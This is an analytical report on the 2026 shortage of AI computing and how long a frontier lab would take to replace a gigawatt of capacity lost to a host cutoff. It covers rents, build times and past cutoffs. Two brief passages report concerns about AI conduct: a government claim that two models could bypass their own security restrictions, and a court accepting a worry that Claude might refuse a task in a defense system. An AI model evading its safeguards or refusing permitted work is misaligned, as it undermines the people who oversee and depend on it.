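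CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026). In November he told analysts that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but had chosen to hold some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). He may have meant chips that will arrive in 2027, which CoreWeave would rather sell later at a higher price. If he meant chips that are already running, a lab that needed to move quickly might get them by paying enough. Intrator also has an interest in telling investors that capacity is scarce.

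### Rents and contract lengths

Rents should rise when few chips are free. They did rise in 2026, though the available measures disagree about how much.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) surveys more than 100 hosts, buyers and brokers about one-year contracts. The Ornn index tracks short-term rents. The venture investor Tunguz cites it, as does The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Information on hosts' own price lists comes from press accounts, Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) for Nebius and International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) for CoreWeave. The last row of the table comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's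 Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200.

| Period | Change in price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | CoreWeave raises prices by more than 20 percent | The Decoder |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | H100 on a one-year contract: $1.70 to $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| February to April 2026 | Blackwell, short-term: $2.75 to $4.08 | The Decoder |
| Early March to late April 2026 | B200, short-term: $2.31 to $4.95 | Tunguz |
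| July to September 2026 | CoreWeave raises prices by 25 percent, then by another 10 | International Business Times |
| October 1, 2026 | Nebius list price for the B200: $7.15 to $8.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| November 28, 2026 | B200 at $9.52 and B300 at $10.85 | EconoTimes |

The spring rise looks steeper when measured from March than from February because rents fell in between. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23 percent below their January level, which would put the January rent at roughly $3. By October, rents were 120 percent above the January level, or about $6.60, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the same index.

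Silicon Data, another price tracker, recorded a much smaller rise. Its B200 rent went from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The two series probably cover different hosts and contract lengths. Advertised rents also differ from actual ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 in mid-October, while an index of actual transactions was at $2.74. The direction of all these series is more reliable than any single figure.

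Even accurate rental prices do not show how many chips are free. SemiAnalysis explains that hosts set a fixed price for on-demand chips and change it only occasionally, so the price can stay flat while the last free chips are rented out. Most computing capacity is rented under longer contracts with unpublished prices. Rental prices can also rise because servers cost more. Memory prices rose sharply in early 2026, and some hosts delayed or abandoned new clusters when server makers passed on the increase.

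Longer contracts reduce the number of chips that come back on the market in a given period. According to The Decoder, by spring 2026 CoreWeave had begun requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. If contract end dates are evenly spread, a quarter of the chips on one-year terms come up for renewal every three months, but only a twelfth of those on three-year terms. Contract length is an imperfect sign of scarcity because hosts also want long contracts to borrow against. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, so it would have this reason to want long contracts even if chips were plentiful.

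### Waiting times and rationing

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100 or H200 GPUs for rent, and half of the hosts it asked had none. It found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to start running before August or September, so a new customer faced a wait of about five months. A frontier lab might wait less, because it can pay more and sign longer contracts than most customers. But it needs thousands of times as many chips, and hosts are less likely to have that many in one place.

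Hosts also ration their capacity. Google told Meta around March that it could not supply all the Gemini access Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Limits Meta’s Use of its Gemini AI Models, FT Reports*. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources.

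A shortage of computing explains Google's limits on Meta better than rivalry does. Google might have had other reasons to limit Meta, which competes with it for advertising and was buying answers from a Google model rather than renting chips. But Google also limited several other clients, though less severely. Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models* notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already said a lack of computing held back the cloud business. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that its researchers had to queue for chips. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX.

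The labs have also been short of computing capacity. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for other products, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for near-term capacity. Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, which means it was down for nearly 23 hours. At the 99.99 percent that established clouds usually achieve, it would have been down for 13 minutes. Software faults may have caused some of those outages, so they are weaker evidence of a shortage than Friar's account.

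### Colossus 1 and forecasts of a glut

The best evidence of spare capacity is Colossus 1, a cluster of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX was able to rent out in full during this shortage. It made up nearly 2 percent of the computing capacity running at the end of 2025. If several other companies could rent out similar clusters, a lab might replace a lost host within weeks.

Colossus 1 seems to have become available by chance, not because owners keep such clusters in reserve, since SpaceX rented it out only after moving its own training elsewhere. Anthropic then took it, which left it unavailable to other labs. No other cluster of that size is known to have become available whole in 2026, even though rents were high enough to reward any owner who offered one.

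Something similar could happen again, though. Meta and Google own large clusters, and either might rent out some capacity if its models fell far enough behind or its plans changed.

SemiAnalysis wrote in spring that stock investors still expected an eventual oversupply of capacity, even as rents climbed. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42 percent in the month before its November results, on worries about slowing AI investment, interest rates and debt. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the shares fall, pointed out that CoreWeave's annualized revenue per megawatt had dropped over the year to $9.2 million.

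Analysts at Bank of America, by contrast, expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2029. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia likewise argued in April that the shortage contradicted talk of a bubble, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). The investors fear that hosts may not earn enough over the life of the chips, and they could be proved right in 2028 even if no chips are free in 2026. If there were a glut, a cutoff would be much less serious because hosts with unused capacity would compete for the lab's business.

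### Replacing one gigawatt

Suppose a lab loses 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, more than a quarter of what Anthropic expected to have in 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so a lab with similar chips would need to replace the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s. Newer chips do the same work with less power. According to SemiAnalysis, 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, the lab would need about 360,000 of them, drawing 0.75 gigawatts.

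If CoreWeave were holding back 5 percent of its running capacity (an invented share), 85 megawatts would be immediately available, or 11 percent of what the lab needs. Other hosts might add some more in small pieces, useful mainly for serving and experiments.

The lab could take over capacity that others already rent. The world's stock of accelerators roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026 and the five leading developers used half of it, everyone else would have about 24 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The lab needs about 4 percent of that. It could outbid existing customers when their contracts come up for renewal, or pay them to sublet. Some customers were already subletting parts of their clusters in March, but SemiAnalysis found that those renting chips on demand would not give them up even as prices rose.

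Renting 360,000 B300s, which are close relatives of the GB300, would cost about $2.9 billion a month at the late-November price of $10.85 an hour. 22V Research reported that recent long-term deals cost $16 million per megawatt a year, or about $1 billion a month for 0.75 gigawatts. The lab would therefore pay nearly three times the long-term price, and probably more, because an order this large would push rents up. A leading lab could afford this for a while, since the monthly bill would be close to what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX.

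Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $1 trillion would buy about 20 gigawatts a year, or 5 a quarter. CoreWeave added just over 0.2 gigawatts in the third quarter. At that pace, it would need nearly a year to replace the capacity the lab had lost, even if the lab got all of CoreWeave's new capacity.

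How long the lab would wait depends on the share of the world's new capacity it could buy on top of its existing orders:

| Share of new capacity | Gigawatts a quarter | Time to obtain 0.75 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 22 to 23 months |
| 5% | 0.25 | 9 months |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4 to 5 months |

Other customers have already booked most of the capacity arriving in the next few months, so the lab's share of new capacity would start low and grow as it outbid them for later deliveries. Nine months is a plausible middle estimate, but a lab that could also buy out existing customers might need only half as long.

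A fast-growing lab could also use chips it has already ordered from other hosts. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Growing from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 over two years would mean adding about 1.3 gigawatts a quarter. At that rate, a lab that lost 1 gigawatt would regain its former size within about three months, provided the orders were not with the host that cut it off. It would still be a gigawatt short of its planned capacity, and its rivals would have kept growing.

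### Why the freed chips don't help the lab

In principle, a cutoff leaves the market with as much computing capacity as before, since the gigawatt of chips that the lab used is still in the host's buildings. But the lab cannot rent those chips, because the host owns them and has just refused to supply it.

The chips the lab left at its old host could help it indirectly if the host rented them to other customers, who would then need fewer chips elsewhere. For example, a CoreWeave customer might move to the old host, freeing its CoreWeave chips for the lab. This would take time, because the customer would have to move its own work and might still be bound by a contract. It would not happen if the host kept the chips for its own models, as Google or SpaceX could.

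A lab that lost TPUs or Trainium would have far fewer places to look for the same kind of chip. According to Epoch AI, TPUs held by Google made up almost a fifth of the world's computing at the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, which would replace less than a third of the lost gigawatt even if every buyer gave up its chips. Trainium is even more concentrated. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at Amazon's main Rainier campus in Indiana, roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's total computing as estimated by Epoch AI. No other host could supply a comparable number of Trainium chips.

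A lab in this position would have to find Nvidia or AMD GPUs in the same shortage other buyers face, and port any software that did not yet run on them. It might need fewer GPUs than its capacity in H100-equivalents suggests, because that unit measures peak speed, and Apple's software reached a much smaller share of peak speed on Trainium2 than on H100s. Porting a training system would take several months by the earlier estimate, about as long as finding the GPUs, so the two delays would largely overlap.

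## Records of how long large clusters take to build

A lab that can't rent enough existing chips has to wait until someone installs new ones. In the fastest large build on record, 100,000 GPUs were running in a disused factory after about four months. Most purpose-built sites took 16 months or more to bring their first building into use, and more than two years to reach a gigawatt. A lab can avoid much of that wait by taking over a site that another customer ordered earlier.

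### From empty land to a working cluster

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date construction at the largest American sites. It measures from when builders visibly clear the land or begin work on an existing building to when a building draws power for computing or looks ready to. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to finish the interior and install the racks and network. The table combines these records with rough estimates for the stages that satellite images don't show.

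| Stage | Usual length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | A few months to over a year | Rough estimate; mostly before Epoch AI's clock starts |
| Power connection | Often two years or more from the grid, under a year with generators on site | Rough estimate for the grid; Colossus 2 for generators |
| Building and cooling | 11 to 13 months for a fast new building | Project Rainier and Abilene |
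| Chip delivery | About three months for 50,000 chips, after a wait for production | Abilene |
| Racks and network | Two to seven months after the building looks finished from above | Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites |
| Testing | A few weeks to two months | Rough estimate |

Builders run several stages at once, so a cluster takes less time to build than the sum of its stages. Oracle's first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, while contractors were still finishing the building, and both stages ended in September. A lab needs the hall, the electricity and the chips before it can use the site, so the slowest stage sets the date.

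Testing is the stage companies document least. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but starting a job is much easier than keeping one going for months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta still used more than 90 percent of the time productively because its software restarted the job quickly. Engineers testing a new cluster therefore look for the faulty chips and cables that cause repeated stops, and check that a job can recover from other stops. In 2023, Google planned to spend a month repairing its unstable H100 cluster, which suggests two months is a reasonable allowance when testing goes badly.

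### Six builds

The dates in the next table come from Epoch AI's records of each site: *Colossus 1* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). New Carlisle is the main campus of Project Rainier. The power figures include electricity for the computing equipment but not for cooling. The months in brackets count from the start of work.

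| Cluster | Work began | First 100 megawatts or more | Full or latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | September 2024: 139 MW (4 months) | July 2025: 340 MW (15 months) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025: 239 MW (8 months) | Late November 2026: 1,246 MW (21 months) |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025: 398 MW (16 months) | October 2026: 1,037 MW (32 months) |
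| Stargate, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025: 103 MW (16 months) | November 2026: 824 MW (29 months) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025: 321 MW (30 months) | June 2026: 636 MW (38 months) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026: 369 MW (33 months) | No change by July 2026; second building expected in February 2027 |

The power figures are estimates, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes as accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. The dates are also approximate, especially those based only on a building's condition in a photograph. But the gap between four months and 33 months is far too large for measurement error to explain.

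Owners often describe their builds as faster than Epoch AI does because they count from a later point. Amazon says it began construction at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI has land clearing starting seven months before Amazon's start date and the seven buildings operational about two months after Amazon says they were running. Both could be right if Amazon leaves out the groundwork and counts a building as running before all its chips are in use. A lab starting a new site would have to wait for the groundwork. Amazon called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when the seven buildings were less than a quarter of the 30 it had planned.

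Microsoft probably builds faster than its long times suggest. It began clearing both Fairwater sites in 2023, before Nvidia had announced the Blackwell chips that now fill them, so it may have changed its plans after work began. In Wisconsin, it has since replaced the design for one part of the site with a nine-building layout that Epoch AI expects to be finished in 2028.

Build times vary similarly across a wider set of sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found sites took between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates when a Texas site for OpenAI will be complete using a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) still recorded no computing power in July 2026 at another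 Texas site, where builders began clearing land in August 2025.

A lab that lost 1 gigawatt of older chips would need about 0.75 gigawatts of new ones, by the earlier estimate. Only three of the six builds had passed that capacity by November 2026. Colossus 2 took under 16 months to do so, New Carlisle about 25 and Abilene 29. A single new site would therefore come too late to replace the lost capacity in the first year of a cutoff.

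### Planned dates and actual dates

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The article adds that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months later.

The six months was probably the time it took to install the cooling equipment. In early September 2025, Epoch AI counted enough chillers on the site to cool 200 megawatts, but workers had not fully connected the gas turbines. The first chips came online in October, after nearly eight months. The site was still at 239 megawatts in January 2026 and did not approach a gigawatt until June.

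Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to come online during the year, and that Colossus 2 was meant to reach that size in 12 months. Colossus 2 took up to 15 and a half months if cooling counts towards the gigawatt. By late November, Epoch AI listed only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle above a gigawatt of computing power, though Abilene would be a third if its cooling counts. In April, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also moved the expected start of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. A lab that plans around a new building should probably add three or four months to the promised date.

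### How Memphis was faster

xAI, the Musk company that has since become part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1. It says that it was told the project would take 24 months and finished in four, according to its website as quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by an investment firm. The exact claim is 122 days. Epoch AI's dates, from a new road on the site on April 24, 2024 to 100,000 H100s on September 2, give 131 days. Counting 122 days back from September 2 leads to May 3, so xAI may simply have left out the first week or so of groundwork.

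The record applies only to the first 100,000 GPUs. xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025, and the site reached its present size in July of that year. Some of the quick solutions did not last. In September 2025, workers removed some of the air-cooled chillers while adding larger cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity fell by about a fifth for several weeks.

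xAI built Colossus and Colossus 2 quickly partly because both started with existing buildings. The first went into a former Electrolux factory that already had a roof, a floor and road access. A new building of this kind takes about a year, so xAI probably saved most of that time.

xAI also made its own electricity. It installed gas turbines at Colossus 1 while it waited for larger connections to the grid, and ran some of them before it had a permit. It obtained one in July 2025, which the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and added large batteries.

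Finally, xAI's chips were ready when the building was. Musk had ordered them in advance and could pay for them, and he controlled other companies with their own orders. In June 2024, CNBC reported that Nvidia was redirecting 12,000 H100s meant for his car company Tesla to his social media company X.

A lab that lost its host unexpectedly could convert an old industrial building. Anthropic met developers and considered converting old coal plants and factories when it was looking for computing power in 2026, according to The Indian Express. It also bought data center equipment ahead of time to speed up construction. Some old plants already have power. The former car factory in Lordstown, Ohio, where one of OpenAI's Stargate sites is under construction, has a substation connected to it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

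Gas turbines are harder to get at short notice. GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large turbines, said in December 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029. Smaller mobile units are easier to lease, but a cluster of several hundred megawatts needs dozens of them, a gas pipeline and usually an air permit. A lab could run them without waiting for the permit, as xAI did, but a court might order it to stop.

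Chips are the advantage a lab is least likely to have. Nobody holds 100,000 unsold accelerators during a shortage, and a lab that rents from hosts normally has no chip orders to redirect, because the hosts place them. Anthropic will be in a better position once deliveries under its Direct plan start in 2027, because it could ask for its leased chips to be sent to a different hall.

### Limits on new construction in late 2026

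Tom Brown of Anthropic said in September 2026 that the industry was "in a huge shortage of the power and labor" needed for AI, The Indian Express reported. Grid operators have to study how each large new customer would affect the network, and often have to build lines and substations before connecting it. In many parts of the United States, applications have arrived much faster than operators can process them.

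On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Better rules could eventually shorten connection queues, but they are unlikely to do so in time for a lab that needs power in 2027.

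Most of Texas has its own grid, outside the commission's authority, and in August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centers. Texas has 15 of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers, more than any other state. The pause mainly delays projects that have not yet been approved, so it makes a half-built Texas site with a working grid connection more valuable and an empty plot there nearly useless to a lab that needs to move quickly.

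Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centers and to bring new generation online. That removes one reason for a utility to refuse, but transformers and transmission lines still take just as long to make and install. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its power connections, and that it could face shortages of chips and data center equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

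Memory is one of the tightest parts of the chip supply. Each accelerator carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had booked its entire memory output for 2026, and Micron said in December 2025 that it had sold all of its high-bandwidth memory for 2026. New factories will not ease the shortage soon. As of that December, Micron expected its first new plant in Idaho to start producing wafers in mid-2027, and turning those wafers into finished memory takes months more.

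A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base, which lets them exchange data very quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. In October 2025, its chief executive said the company was still adding packaging capacity for 2026 to narrow the gap between supply and demand. TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs all need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a lab can't avoid either shortage by choosing a different chip.

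Local opposition is less predictable. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown has banned future data centers and that residents have opposed OpenAI's site in Michigan. In Memphis, which allowed the record build of 2024, the city council considered a 12-month moratorium on new data centers. Baxtel's *xAI* reports that the council voted 7 to 5 on October 6, 2026, to postpone the decision for two weeks, the second such delay. A town can delay a new site for a year, but it has much less power over one that already has its permits.

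### Taking over an order

Because of these limits, a lab would usually get capacity sooner by taking over a slot than by starting a new site. A slot is a building or a batch of chips that a customer has already ordered, along with its place in the queue for power, equipment and production. If that customer gives up the slot, another can have the capacity close to the original date.

In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus, and Microsoft leased the two expansion buildings from Crusoe, the developer, according to Baxtel. The campus already had contractors and power equipment in place. OpenAI gave up the expansion by choice, though. A lab cut off by its host would have to find a customer whose plans had changed or pay one to give up its space.

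The time a slot saves depends on how far the work has progressed. The next table applies the records above to a lab that has the money and the chips.

| What the lab takes over | Time to first use |
|---|---|
| Bare land | 16 months or more |
| An existing shell, with power available or turbines in hand | 4 to 8 months |
| A new building with its roof complete | 5 to 10 months |
| A building that looks finished from outside | 2 to 7 months |

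A building typically takes 16 months from bare land to first use, including 5 months after the roof is on. A lab that takes over a building once it has a roof therefore saves 11 months. It saves less if the building was designed for a previous customer whose chips need different cooling or power distribution. For example, a hall planned for air-cooled Trainium would need substantial changes before it could hold Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks. If the building comes without chips, their delivery may well take longer than construction.

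Anthropic normally buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. This fits the 16 months from land clearing to first use at Abilene and New Carlisle, but is well short of the 2 to 2.5 years for a full gigawatt. Anthropic therefore seems to buy mostly at sites where work has started or is about to, and to take the capacity one building at a time. A lab that bought with the same lead time in December 2026 would get its chips between December 2027 and June 2028. If it could use a building that already had a roof and chips on order, it could start around the middle of 2027.

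Anthropic's existing orders would not fill the gap much sooner. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that if SpaceX gave notice as early as its contract allows, Anthropic could start losing SpaceX capacity in April 2027, before most of the intended replacements are ready. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable deals, Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. Another $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity arrives between 2028 and 2031.

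Anthropic's firm long-term deals help more, with about $45.8 billion in payments expected in the year to September 2027. SpaceX's capacity costs roughly $37 billion a year at the full rate, so Anthropic would lose capacity worth nearly as much as those deals supply. The loss in chips is probably proportionally smaller, because short-term capacity costs more per chip, but the firm deals also have to cover Anthropic's planned growth.

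Few blocks of new capacity are large enough to replace a gigawatt alone. Two of the largest due in early 2027 are the second building at Fairwater Wisconsin, with about 370 megawatts, and the third at Colossus 2, with roughly 285 megawatts still to come. Together they would supply most of the 0.75 gigawatts. But Microsoft and SpaceX own the chips in these buildings and have uses for them. A lab that had just lost one of those companies as its host could hope to get only the other's building.

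## Cutoffs and interruptions that have happened

By late November 2026, no host was known to have cut off a frontier lab. But the record covers a total of only very roughly 20 years, counting separately the time each lab has rented from each of its large hosts. If the risk of a cutoff were 14 percent a year for each lab and host, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time, so the lack of known cutoffs rules out only a high risk.

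The closest cases each resemble one part of a cutoff. One government order would have forced hosts to drop Anthropic, and another made Anthropic switch off two models. Two cloud customers were expelled by their hosts, and there were several large outages.

### The order against Anthropic's partners

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. The label lets the department exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. Hegseth added that, effective immediately, no company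 doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, together with Oracle, hold a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that the Pentagon awarded in 2022. Renting chips to Anthropic is a commercial activity, so on a literal reading of the government's order, each host had to give up either Anthropic or the military that same evening. At the time, Anthropic got most of its computing from Amazon and Google. It would also have struggled to escape the order by changing hosts, because on that reading it covered nearly all of them, including Oracle and SpaceX, which sell to the military too.

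According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day as Hegseth's post, a designation can legally restrict only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. The formal letters that reached Anthropic on March 4 covered only sensitive military systems and did not mention the wider ban in his post.

The hosts read the designation narrowly. Microsoft said on March 5 that its lawyers had studied it and that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the department, according to Gold in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business*. Google and Amazon made similar statements. All three were talking mainly about selling Claude to their customers, not about renting chips to Anthropic. Microsoft also said it could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects",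 which is broad enough to include both. No report has emerged of any of the three reducing Anthropic's supply.

Microsoft (2026) still filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit on March 10. It asked the court to pause the designation and pointed out that the department had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no time. It also warned that working with Anthropic carried a new business risk, partly because the government might try to ban commercial dealings with the company.

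At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he didn't know why Hegseth had announced it. He also said the department did not intend to drop contractors over separate dealings with Anthropic. But the government would not agree to a court order against the ban, because it was "continuing to assess the situation". Judge Rita Lin's opinion, published in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026), treats that refusal as a reason to issue an order. She issued the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on March 26 and delayed its effect for seven days.

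Anthropic got its ruling 27 days after Hegseth's post, and the ruling could take effect on day 34 at the earliest. That is quick for a federal court, but if the hosts had obeyed the post, Anthropic would have been without most of its chips for more than a month before the ruling could take effect. Even then, the order would not have required any host to take Anthropic back.

Many of Anthropic's customers reacted more nervously than its hosts. Within days, three deals worth more than $180 million fell apart, and over a hundred companies wrote to Anthropic with questions. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. These customers had no legal duty to leave, but customers can often switch to another company's model quickly, so a threat can evidently cost a lab a lot of money even when its hosts do nothing.

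The hosts' later contracts are better evidence of what they thought than their statements in March. After the injunction, the terms of Anthropic's large commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026, and SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. By then, three large military contractors considered Anthropic safe enough to deal with, two of them under contracts of seven years or more.

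Two courts have since reached different results. On August 27 Lin ruled that no statute authorized the ban on contractors, as the government had conceded, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the department's worry that Claude might refuse a task in a critical defense system, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Military contractors must still keep Claude out of the work that the second designation covers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

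Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the court decides, the surviving designation concerns the use of Claude in defense work and does not stop a host from renting chips to Anthropic.

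### Two models switched off in June 2026

In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, the government said the models could bypass their own security restrictions. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) called the ban abrupt. Anthropic and the government then agreed on safeguards, and the models came back after about 18 days.

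An export rule is aimed at foreigners, so Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it probably had no reliable way to sort millions of users by nationality in an afternoon. Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that leaders in Europe and Canada took the episode as a warning that Washington could cut off projects in their countries too.

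The order shows how fast a lab can stop serving a model worldwide. A host could stop it at least as fast by closing the lab's accounts or turning off the machines. But in June Anthropic kept its chips, its weights and its older models. It could use the idle chips for other work and restart the two models as soon as it had permission, so the 18 days were the time it took to negotiate. A lab whose host had taken back the chips would also need either 18 days of successful talks or a new host.

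### Parler and Amazon

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon, which hosted Parler, told the company that it was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. On Saturday, January 9, Amazon wrote that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday. Parler had little more than a day to move, and it went offline early on Monday.

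Parler returned on February 15, after 35 days offline, hosted by a small Los Angeles company called SkySilk. At first only existing users could log in. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had expected to be back within about a week because his engineers had avoided software that runs only at Amazon. Amazon had also promised to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it elsewhere. The return took five weeks mainly because other companies refused to work with Parler, not because of the time needed to port software or copy data. Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores, and Matze said that one supplier after another had dropped the company.

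Parler sued Amazon on the day it went offline and asked for an order to restore the service. A judge refused ten days later. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice, but the contract let Amazon suspend or terminate the service immediately if the customer broke the rules.

Most hosts would want a frontier lab's business, unless the same scandal or government order deterred them all, but they would have few chips to offer. Parler needed only ordinary servers. If it used 1,000 of them at 500 watts each, which is a guess, it drew half a megawatt, or one two-thousandth of the gigawatt in the earlier example. Dozens of companies could have supplied that from stock. Parler's 35 days therefore show how long an unpopular customer may need to find a willing host, but they don't help estimate how long a popular one would wait for 360,000 GPUs.

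### The Israeli military unit and Microsoft

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because mass surveillance of civilians broke its terms of service. It kept providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity.

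By then the unit had apparently moved its recordings. The Guardian reported that as much as 8,000 terabytes had left Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Nobody has reported any downtime. An Israeli official said the military had lost no operational capability, though Israel would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

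The unit had about seven weeks between the first article and Microsoft's announcement, and it seems to have done the urgent part of the move in the first week. Copying 8,000 terabytes in seven days takes a steady 106 gigabits a second, close to the slower of the two links assumed earlier for a lab. If "within days" is accurate and the unit did not already hold copies elsewhere, a well-prepared customer can evidently reach such speeds in practice.

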